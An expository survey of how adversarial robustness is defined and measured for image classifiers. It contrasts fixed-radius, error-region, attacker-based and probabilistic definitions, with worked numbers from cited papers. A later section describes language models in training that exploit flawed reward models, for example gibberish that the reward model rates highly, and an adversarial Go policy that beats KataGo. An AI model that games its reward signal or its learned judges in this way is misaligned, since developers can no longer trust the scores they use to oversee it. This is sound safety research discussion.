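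No choice of radius avoids both kinds of error. Tramèr and colleagues made two altered copies of a photograph of a goldfinch. In one they replaced the bird with a pineapple, and in the other they added random noise that nobody would notice. Both changes have the same ℓ2 length. A model that keeps its answer for every change of that length will call the pineapple a goldfinch. If the radius is smaller, the definition doesn't cover the noisy copy, so a model can mislabel it and still count as robust.

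Ordinary testing also rarely reveals excessive invariance. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so the test set rarely contains images halfway between two digits. Training with small rotations and shifts made the robust models agree with people more often, though still less often than the undefended network did.

A change of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel is much larger than the standard 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The problem is smaller at 8/255 but still present. Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 altered images that no longer clearly matched their labels.

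### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Training a model for robust accuracy usually lowers its ordinary accuracy, by about six points for the leading CIFAR-10 model. Whether this loss can be avoided depends partly on which label counts as correct for the altered input.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for an artificial dataset. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y 95% of the time. Each of d further features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any one of these further features predicts y barely better than chance, but their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y 99.9% of the time.

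Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Shifting each hint by 0.06 against the label moves the mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the sign of the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack hardly affects the first feature, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, while a more accurate one has to rely on the hints. If p is the reliability of the first feature, the theorem says that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

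p/(1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95, this is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The proof compares the answer on the altered input with the label of the original, which is the corrupted-instance definition. But after the attack, the hints look exactly as they would for the opposite label, so anyone who saw only the altered features should guess the opposite label, as the accurate classifier does. If the true label of an input is whichever label is most probable given its features, this answer is correct and the best ordinary classifier has no error-region risk. Someone who accepts the theorem's definition can reply that a shift of 0.06 doesn't change what a thing is, and that Tsipras and colleagues mean changes that people would ignore. This is a disagreement about what makes a label true, which can't be settled mathematically.

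Measurements on real networks raise a similar issue. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet classifiers and finds that smaller changes are enough to fool the more accurate ones. According to its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ size of the change needed roughly halves as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. One of its explanations is that telling dog breeds apart requires sensitivity to small differences. An accurate model should have some of that sensitivity, but a measure based on changed answers counts it as a weakness.

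Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the classes in real image datasets, unlike those in the artificial one, are far apart. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, while the usual perturbation radius is 0.031. For MNIST the smallest distance is 0.737. They prove that if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at radius r. Choosing the nearest class is enough, because an input that has moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from any other.

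On this view, the trade-off comes from current training methods. Yang and colleagues found that robust networks had large gaps between their training and test accuracy, and that dropout, a standard remedy, narrowed those gaps and improved accuracy in some cases. Their proof concerns whole classes, but they could measure only the images in the datasets, as they acknowledge. The proof also shows that a good classifier exists without showing how to train one.

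Half of their MNIST separation of 0.737 is about 0.37, so the nearest-class rule would keep the original label at a radius of 0.3. But in the human study, the program's alterations at that radius changed the label that people gave to 21 of 100 images, and the rule would get all 21 wrong. The separation of the datasets therefore removes the conflict between accuracy and robust accuracy only if the original labels are still correct for the altered images.

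Chowdhury and Urner argue in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) that the radius should instead adapt to the gap between classes around each input. They construct datasets on which the best classifier for a fixed radius is drastically different from the best ordinary classifier. In the one-number example, the adaptive radius would be below 0.3 at the input 0.3 and below 0.01 at the input 0.01. The perfect classifier would then count as robust, but setting the radius requires knowing roughly where the true boundary lies.

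### When classes overlap

So far every input has had one true label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If 70% of the animals that produce such a picture are cats, the best answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs:

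β = average over x of [ 1 − the probability of the most likely label given x ]

Zhang and Sun argue that requiring a constant answer within a radius blurs the classes into each other and raises the minimum error. This happens even if the classes only touch. In the one-number example, suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The Bayes error is zero, but at a radius of 0.4 the perfect classifier gives a constant answer only for inputs at least 0.4 from the boundary. Its robust accuracy is therefore 60%, the highest any classifier can achieve.

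For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun estimate that certified robust accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%, compared with 62.84% for the best method in 2023. This limit is uncertain because it relies on an estimate of the true distribution of the classes, which nobody knows. If it applies at a radius of 8/255 or less, it is also hard to reconcile with the 75.28% that Amini and colleagues' network scored under AutoAttack. Both figures can be right only if AutoAttack missed adversarial inputs near about one test image in thirteen. The argument that overlap between classes limits robust accuracy doesn't depend on the exact figure. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) adds that the limit can be much higher if the definition tolerates errors on a small share of nearby inputs.

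### Who decides the true label?

In formal work, the true label comes from an oracle, a function that gives the correct answer for any input. Jacobsen and colleagues say the oracle may be a human decision-maker or the unknown function a learner is trying to recover. Tramèr and colleagues let it return no label for images that nobody could classify. In experiments, a panel of people has to stand in for the oracle, and the researchers must decide how many people to ask and how much agreement to require. If the human study had required 90% agreement instead of 70%, it could not have found more changed labels.

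Small perturbations also affect people. Diochnos and colleagues discuss a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues on images that may fool people who have limited time to decide, and remark that the images are confusing enough for "I do not know" to be a plausible answer. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Sharif and colleagues in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. They also cite an example in which a change of 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and both are valid ImageNet labels.

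If a small change misleads people as well as the model, one can say either that the true label has changed or that the people are mistaken. The choice depends on what the label is supposed to describe. If it describes the object that was photographed, altering the file cannot change it, just as a damaged stop sign is still a stop sign, and the corrupted-instance definition is the right one. Diochnos and colleagues explain that the name refers to the classifier's task of recovering the original's label from a corrupted copy. If the label describes what the picture now shows, altering the file can change it, and the error-region definition fits better. For example, a postal machine should read a 5 on an envelope as a 5 even if somebody made it by altering a 3.

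Defenders of the fixed radius can reply that their definition needs no true labels for altered inputs. As Gourdeau and colleagues concede, evaluating the corrupted-instance risk at x requires only the model and the label of x, which comes with the dataset. Evaluating the error-region risk requires true labels for inputs outside the dataset, and an ordinary photograph has far too many neighbours for people to label. The corrupted-instance risk also works when some inputs have no single true label, as with the cat that may be a dog.

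Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining robustness and estimating it are separate questions. Researchers can measure robust accuracy while recognising that it only approximates robustness under the error-region definition.

People can also relabel the altered images that a model got wrong, as they did for Bartoldson and colleagues, but excessive invariance is much harder to detect this way. They would have to inspect the images on which the model kept its answer, and attacks that search for a changed answer don't single out the few whose true label has changed.

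## Robustness as resistance to a realistic attacker

Robust accuracy and error-region risk both start from an ordinary input and consider those near it. A real attacker may have no ordinary input to start from, or no reason to stay near it. Some researchers therefore choose which inputs to count based on what the attacker wants, knows and can get away with submitting. On this view, a model is robust if such attackers rarely get the error they want, however far their inputs are from anything in the test set.

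In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) defends a definition of this kind. He and Szegedy had used the term "adversarial examples" for faint changes to clean images, but by 2018 he preferred to include any input that an attacker has designed to make a model make a mistake. For example, he photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model's only tag for the picture was "material". He hadn't altered the picture, but he had deliberately looked for a setting that would confuse the model, so the picture counts as an adversarial example under his definition.

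The definition measures mistakes against correct behaviour rather than human perception. People fall for optical illusions, and Goodfellow would like machines to be harder to fool than people. Human labellers are only the best available guide to what a photograph shows.

This definition also counts failed attempts as adversarial inputs. If only successful attempts counted, a model's error rate on adversarial inputs would always be 100%. If all attempts count, researchers can report that a model withstood, say, 60% of them. But that figure depends on how good the attempts were, so a model can look robust because its attackers were unskilled.

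### Five allowed sets

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, adopt this definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) and sort attackers by what inputs they may submit. The five sets of allowed inputs differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input and in what requirements the result must meet.

| Allowed set | Starting input | Condition on the result | Example |
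|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | Nobody can tell it from the starting input | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | It still shows the same content | Pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It seems genuine to a person | Hidden command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a certain kind of content | Spam |
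| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Stolen phone |

A pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view match without being caught by software that looks for copyrighted video. The stream has to remain watchable, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with cropping or a recording of someone's television screen. Pirates already use these methods, which change the video in large and obvious ways.

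In the voice assistant case, an attacker hides a command, perhaps one to unlock a door, in a voicemail or a television advertisement. The sound needs to seem innocent only if somebody is listening and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud. Gilmer and colleagues admit that these conditions may not hold for real assistants. If nobody is in the room, the attacker can play any noise that works.

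A spammer can use any wording or picture that delivers the advertisement. Some spammers put the text in an image made from scratch to get past filters, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. Malware can likewise be any program that still does its damage. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face can show the camera anything they can physically build.

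It also matters whether the attacker or the defender has to commit to a method first. If the attacker does, the defender can collect examples and train on them, and Goodfellow thinks the defender usually wins. Websites that used distorted text to keep out bots were in this attacker's position, and neural networks learned to read the text. An attacker who can study the finished model and adapt to it is much harder to stop.

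### Does any attacker need an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep an altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Subtle changes often help attackers by giving them deniability or delaying discovery. But if a subtle change fails, they can usually make a bigger one or start from a different input.

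Papers on small perturbations often mention an attacker who alters a stop sign slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens. Designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway, because wind also blows signs over.

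The example also shows a limit of Goodfellow's definition. If the camera's picture of a junction contains no upright stop sign, "no stop sign" may be the right answer. The attacker has then caused a crash without causing a classification error. Gilmer and colleagues accept that when attackers have such options, studying adversarial inputs may miss what matters for security.

They make the same argument about other popular examples. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines could subtly alter a number plate, but if the system misreads the plate, the photograph may just go to a human reviewer. A retractable cover or fake mud would stop the reviewer from reading the plate too. An intruder who has to get past both a face scanner and a guard would prefer a good mask to glasses that fool only the scanner.

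The best counterexample appeared a few months later in *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018), a study of ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. *AdVersarial* argues that the usual rules fit this case perfectly. The blocker runs on the user's computer, so an advertising network can download it and inspect the model. The network has to get a particular advertisement past the blocker without users noticing anything, and it can't keep drawing new ones until one gets through. The researchers evaded or falsely triggered all seven visual detectors they tested, with a 100% success rate.

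The advertisement example answers the objection that no real attacker has to work from a fixed starting input with full knowledge of the model, but it is weaker support for requiring that the altered input be indistinguishable from the original. Users never see the original advertisement, so they can't compare the two, and they would take a faint background texture as part of the design. The altered advertisement has to look normal and still sell the product, so the change is closer to a content-preserving perturbation than to an indistinguishable one.

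Evidence about actual attackers mostly favours Gilmer and colleagues. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published "real-world" cases, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. In some, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. In others, academics had carried it out without malice, or the defender could have largely prevented it without machine learning. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a joint study by Apruzzese and others from industry and academia, who could not identify any attacker who computed gradients. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone had used gradients to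 evade an intrusion detector. This evidence suggests that such attacks are not yet attackers' usual method, but it can't show that they never happen, because successful attackers don't publish their methods.

### Attackers who change nothing

If the attacker may choose the input, the simplest attack is to submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It works against every model with a non-zero error rate, and works sooner against many defended models because defences often raise that rate. The leading defended network for CIFAR-10 gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On average, the attacker would need about 16 images to find an error in the defended network and about 200 in the ordinary classifier.

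Gilmer and colleagues conclude that if a defence raises the ordinary error rate, one should assume it makes the system less secure. Goodfellow disagrees in a separate passage of the same paper, because he thinks the total number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast one-step method behind the panda picture reaches only a tiny share of all possible images, but it almost always finds an error among them in an undefended model.

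He suggests choosing between models according to how often one expects attacks. Suppose a share q of inputs are attacks within the usual radius, and the ordinary classifier gets all of those wrong. The defended CIFAR-10 network gains 75.28 points on the attacked inputs and loses 5.9 points on the rest, so it is the better choice if

75.28 × q > 5.9 × (1 − q)

which means q has to exceed about 7.3%. Goodfellow gives a similar threshold, 7.1%, for two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Both thresholds could be too low, because a better attack might fool the defended networks more often. They also assume that attackers keep within the radius.

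Gilmer and colleagues tested what happens when attackers don't stay within a set limit on pixel changes. They used a handwritten-digit network that Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and that nobody had yet broken within that limit. Gilmer's group changed only background pixels more than two steps away from any bright pixel of the digit. Anyone can still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. They typically needed six tries to find an error, without any access to the network's weights.

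Enlarging the radius would not help, because the images with altered backgrounds are so far from the originals that a radius wide enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits. At least for these images, then, a rule that the content must stay the same can't be expressed as a limit on ℓp distance.

### Small perturbations as a minimal test

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues agree that limits on ℓp distance are a poor match for real threats. They defend these limits as a minimal test, because a model that fails on small perturbations will "almost certainly" fail against a realistic attacker too.

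This is plausible for attackers who can upload an image file, since most of them can make the small changes, but it is doubtful elsewhere. An intrusion detector, for example, receives interdependent measurements of network traffic, so an attacker can't adjust each one freely. The detector might fail on combinations of values that no real traffic could produce.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had also hoped that solutions to this toy problem would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues report that by 2018 the best solutions came from training directly on the measure, and these did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

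Goodfellow still thinks the toy problem is useful for basic research, but he treats closeness only as a way to copy labels from nearby originals without paying people to label every image. The radius should therefore be as large as possible without changing the true label. He calls it a common misconception that the radius is meant to keep changes invisible.

Carlini and colleagues also give a reason to search for adversarial inputs when there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A deliberate search can find it much sooner, and if a determined search finds no failure, that is evidence that one won't happen by chance either.

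### What small perturbations reveal about a model

Small perturbations can also show what a model relies on. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

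average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ for each input:

average of [ the minimum, over allowed δ, of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. One example is the average of the many weak hints in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial dataset.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that real photographs contain many such features, that networks learn them because they help with classification, and that attackers exploit them. To test this, they picked a random new label for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave that label, and then relabelled the image to match. A picture that plainly shows a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the resulting training set looks almost entirely mislabelled to a person.

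They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so that all dogs might become cats. A network that learned the visible shapes would call every real dog a cat, but the new network still got 43.7% right. It must have learned something from the faint changes that also holds for real cats, which is hard to explain if the changes were meaningless noise.

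One could object that the alterations also strengthened some robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite a response by Goh, who found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy in the random version. The leakage can't explain the harder version, where robust features predict the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues also accept a response by Nakkiran, who built adversarial inputs without using non-robust features. No network could learn to classify real images from these inputs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such inputs "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. So the experiment shows that many adversarial inputs come from useful features, but not that all of them do.

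Others question how fundamental these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In small artificial networks, they could change either robustness or superposition by changing the other. For a standard image network, they report only that adversarial training affected superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts. It argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, and that the network needs less superposition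 because it has fewer features to store.

This research requires adversarial inputs to be close to the originals, although no attacker would need them to be. Whether a feature is robust depends on which perturbations are allowed, and people choose perturbations that they themselves would ignore. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial inputs a human phenomenon. A network trained only to predict labels can rely on a faint but predictive pattern just as it can rely on a pair of ears.

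### When the attacker is another AI system

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that the attacker may be an AI system in training. Developers often use one AI system to train another. For example, they train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some strange answers, training will push the language model towards them.

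FAR.AI notes that the adversary may be a fairly stupid optimisation process, so Goodfellow's requirement that an attacker design the input on purpose is too narrow here. The problem already occurs in reward models, which give high scores to some gibberish. FAR.AI rates the risk as high for methods that train on a helper's scores. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation of human examples and for tools that only inspect the main system, because these give the main system less incentive to exploit the helper. FAR.AI acknowledges that these ratings are subjective.

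Great skill does not guarantee safety either. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. It had to make legal moves, but the positions it could steer towards were not restricted to any radius.

Developers do use one form of closeness. To keep the language model from producing gibberish, they subtract from its reward a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is usually proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of giving that answer to the original model's. It measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, rather than the distance between two inputs. The defender also enforces this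 closeness, whereas a radius in image research is only an assumption about what attackers will do.

The penalty discourages strange answers but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the original model produces a certain string of gibberish once in a million answers. A new model that always produces it has a divergence from the original of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. If the penalty is a tenth of the divergence, it is 1.38 points, and the gibberish still scores better after the penalty than the original model's usual answers if the reward model scores it more than 1.38 points higher.

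FAR.AI would consider adversarial robustness solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, a standard that doesn't involve distance. A system that someone could repeatedly trick into giving away 10% more in a trade would still meet it. By this standard, FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, 45% that they would do so afterwards and 35% that they never would.

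The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes a similar argument about any learned judge of plans or actions. A judge that is right on nearly all natural inputs may still be unsafe for steering an enormous search. If it wrongly rates one plan in a million as excellent, a search through a billion plans will find about a thousand of these mistakes. If truly excellent plans are rarer than one in a million, most of the top-rated plans will be bad.

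The essay describes a 2018 disagreement between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected that networks trained by gradient descent would always contain "weird squiggles", errors that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano thought that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. The essay leans cautiously towards Christiano because of an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They altered images to fool adversarially trained classifiers and found that the same alterations changed what people saw. The alterations had an ℓ2 length of up to 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Random changes of that size had no effect on people.

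The result is encouraging for images but doesn't show that the method would work for a judge of plans. Adversarial training gives each altered input the label of the nearby original. As a commenter on the essay objects, this doesn't help against a powerful optimiser, because we have to assume it may submit anything, including plans unlike any that people have rated. Developers could ask people to rate the strange plans directly, but that is slow and expensive. People may also be vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues is evidence that they are, at least when they see an image for less than a second.

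## Robustness as the rarity of errors among nearby inputs

Robust accuracy depends on the worst input within the radius. Some researchers think this is the wrong summary for most purposes, so they instead measure the share of nearby inputs that produce errors and call the result probabilistic robustness.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, gave the first formal definition. It needs a probability distribution p over inputs and a function s(x) that is zero or more wherever the model makes an error. For a classifier, s(x) is the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original label. The measure is then

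I = Pr over x drawn from p [ s(x) ≥ 0 ]

If p is uniform over all inputs within the radius, I is the fraction of that region's volume in which the model makes errors. A certified image has I = 0. (The converse isn't quite true, because a single isolated error takes up no volume.)

Webb and colleagues object that once someone has found one error, a yes-or-no test doesn't show how robust the network is. If there are no errors, proving it usually takes too much computation. They also object that the minimum distance to an error shows little about how common errors are. For example, a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car is unlikely ever to be free of mistakes, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. Most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of an error is below that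 level.

### Tolerating a few errors

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turn this into a pass mark for each image. For a tolerance ρ, they define

ProbAcc(ρ) = share of test images for which Pr over δ [ f(x + δ) = y ] ≥ 1 − ρ

With ρ = 1%, an image counts as correct if the model gives the right label for at least 99% of random perturbations. They also devised a training method for this measure, which draws random perturbations of each image and reduces the average loss on the worst of them. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255:

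| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack | ProbAcc at ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial (Madry's method) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| For random perturbations | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The third network is the most robust of the three when measured by the rarity of errors, but the least robust against an attacker. For most test images, at least 99% of the perturbations within the radius cause no error, yet an attacker can nearly always find one that does.

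Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a sliding scale instead of a pass mark. For a loss L, they calculate

( average over δ of L^q )^(1/q)

At q = 1 this is the average loss, and as q grows without limit it approaches the worst loss. For example, let L be 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer. (They use smoother losses.) If 1% of perturbations cause errors, the formula gives 0.01 at q = 1, 0.1 at q = 2 and 0.63 at q = 10. If one in a million does, it gives 0.25 at q = 10.

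Rice and colleagues think people probably want a measure between the average and the worst case, because the worst case can depend on a vanishingly small region and an average can hide a small region that matters. Robey and colleagues reply that q has no clear meaning, so its value is hard to choose. That seems right, and a tolerance of 1% is much easier to explain to a manufacturer. The scale is also hard to measure at high q, where a few rare perturbations dominate the average. Rice and colleagues therefore move their samples gradually towards perturbations with a high loss, so their measurement is partly a search for those perturbations.

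### A guarantee for the whole model

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, would rather do without the tolerance. They point out that nobody can confirm from a finite sample that an image meets it, so a practical test also needs a significance level α, the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. The final figure is then a probability about a probability about a probability. Their alternative, "tower robustness", is the chance that the model is right when one picks a random image and then a random input within its radius:

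TR = Pr over x, y and x′ [ f(x′) = y ]

This is ordinary accuracy on randomly altered images. It is easy to interpret, but unlike the tolerance version, it can't distinguish a model that errs on 1% of the inputs around every image from one that errs on all the inputs around 1% of images.

Mu and Lim also derive a guaranteed range for TR from the share A of test images that pass a statistical test at tolerance κ (the same quantity as ρ):

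(1 − κ)(A − α)/(1 + α) < TR < 1 − κ + κA/(1 − α)

With A = 90%, κ = 1% and α = 5%, TR lies between 80.1% and 99.9%. This range is wide and still depends on both unwanted parameters. A simpler method, testing one random neighbour of each of 10,000 test images, gives a narrower range. TR is then within 1.4 points of the observed accuracy at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error.

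### Rare errors can be very close

It is tempting to assume that if errors are rare among nearby inputs, the nearest one must be far away. In high dimensions this is wrong, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show by how much. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. The ℓ2 distance from the original image to the boundary is then

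d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

This is the formula behind randomised smoothing, with μ = 1 − p. If the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.326, or about 0.23, away, however many numbers the image contains.

The length of the noise, however, does grow with the number of values in the image. For n values it is typically σ√n, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 38.8 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy for the CIFAR-10 image and 167 times closer for the photograph.

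The reason, as in the cat-and-dog example, is that random changes mostly cancel out, so noise typically moves an image only about σ towards or away from the boundary. In that example, the boundary was 0.54 away. Noise with σ = 0.1 is about ten times that long, but it turns the cat into a dog only about three times in 100 million.

Making errors rarer also adds surprisingly little to the distance to the nearest one. If the error rate at σ = 0.1 fell from 1% to one in a billion, that distance would grow only from 0.23 to 0.60.

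The same geometry underlies a theorem by Robey and colleagues about two classes with Gaussian distributions and perturbations drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. With a tolerance of ρ, the best linear classifier is also the best against worst-case perturbations of a smaller radius. This radius is the distance from the ball's centre at which a flat cut removes a share ρ of its volume. In 3,072 dimensions with ρ = 1%, it is about 0.042ε. As the number of dimensions grows, the accuracy lost to robustness falls to zero for any fixed ρ above zero, but not for ρ = 0.

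Robey and colleagues present this as a way out of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But it also means that a 1% tolerance makes the requirement much weaker than it sounds, because ignoring one perturbation in a hundred has the same effect here as dividing the radius by 24.

### How well the relation holds for real networks

Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what a flat boundary would give. They conclude that adversarial inputs are no closer than one should expect from the networks' errors on noisy images, and that explaining them doesn't require the boundaries to have any strange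 properties.

The fit is looser for single images. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph with noise of σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula gave a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "miniature poodle" image, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. A distance estimated from the noise rate for one wrong label can therefore be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

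The formula was also least accurate for networks trained to be robust. Errors were further away than it predicted for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which deviated from the formula more than the other networks did. Madry's network for handwritten digits withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise. So the formula is a decent approximation for ordinary networks, but it can't replace direct measurement for defended ones.

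Whatever the shape of the boundary, if a model gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, since it keeps errors as far from the noisy copies as this theorem allows. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half the noisy images have an error within 0.23. The theorem applies to the noisy copies, though, and the original image could be further from an error.

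### Accidents and attackers

The best argument for measuring rarity is that accidental changes to an input, such as those caused by sensor noise, vibration or changes in temperature, result from chance rather than a search for the network's weakest point. If a camera produces a harmful pattern once in a trillion frames, the pattern's rarity matters much more than its existence.

Rarity is also easier to measure than the worst case. If a network makes no errors on 300 random perturbations of an image, its error rate on such perturbations is below 1%, with 95% confidence. This test works for a network of any size and requires no knowledge of its design. But small samples can mislead. Mu and Lim report that Robey and colleagues used 100 samples per image. With that many samples, an image with a true error rate of 2% would pass a 1% tolerance about 40% of the time.

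Very rare errors need a different method, since showing that a rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion error-free samples. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which dates from 1951. They draw a batch of inputs, keep those closest to causing an error (say the top tenth), and refill the batch with randomly varied copies that are at least as close. They repeat this until the batch contains errors. If they keep a tenth in each of nine rounds, the estimated error rate is one in a billion, although no round involves estimating a probability smaller than one in ten. They also stop if the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, because the process would never end if the network had no errors. Engineers have used the same technique to estimate how often self-driving systems fail, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical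 Systems* (2020).

One objection is that an attacker does not sample at random. By following the gradient, an attacker can reach an error that random sampling would almost never find, which is why the third network in the table scored 88.55% under random sampling but 0.71% under attack. Any tolerance above zero leaves this possible, because the attacker needs only one of the tolerated errors.

Defenders of the measure mostly accept this but reply that the two measures have different uses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, describe probabilistic robustness as a complement to worst-case robustness, suited to natural noise and to attackers who only try random changes. The reply is sound as long as nobody uses a probabilistic robustness figure as evidence of robustness to more capable attackers.

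Ford and colleagues argue that a model which makes errors in random noise is already insecure. They also tested several published defences that others had broken, and found that none had improved accuracy in noise. They suggest testing new defences in noise as an easy check. Failing this check is a good reason to suspect a defence, although passing it proves little, as Robey and colleagues' network shows.

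### Which distribution?

An error rate is only defined for a particular distribution of inputs, and choosing that distribution means deciding how much each input counts. Most experiments use uniform or Gaussian noise that changes each number independently. Under such noise, the chance that all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image rise together is one in 2³⁰⁷², so the noise almost never brightens the whole image, even slightly. A model could fail on every brightened photograph and still get a nearly perfect score, although changes in brightness are among the most common variations between photographs.

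Small differences in the distribution can greatly affect accuracy. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images. It was 57% accurate under heavy Gaussian noise, but only 10% accurate on a published set of JPEG-compressed images with the same kind of noise, although people can hardly see the difference. Adversarial training helped against noise and blur, but under the most severe change of contrast it lowered accuracy from about 85% to 55%.

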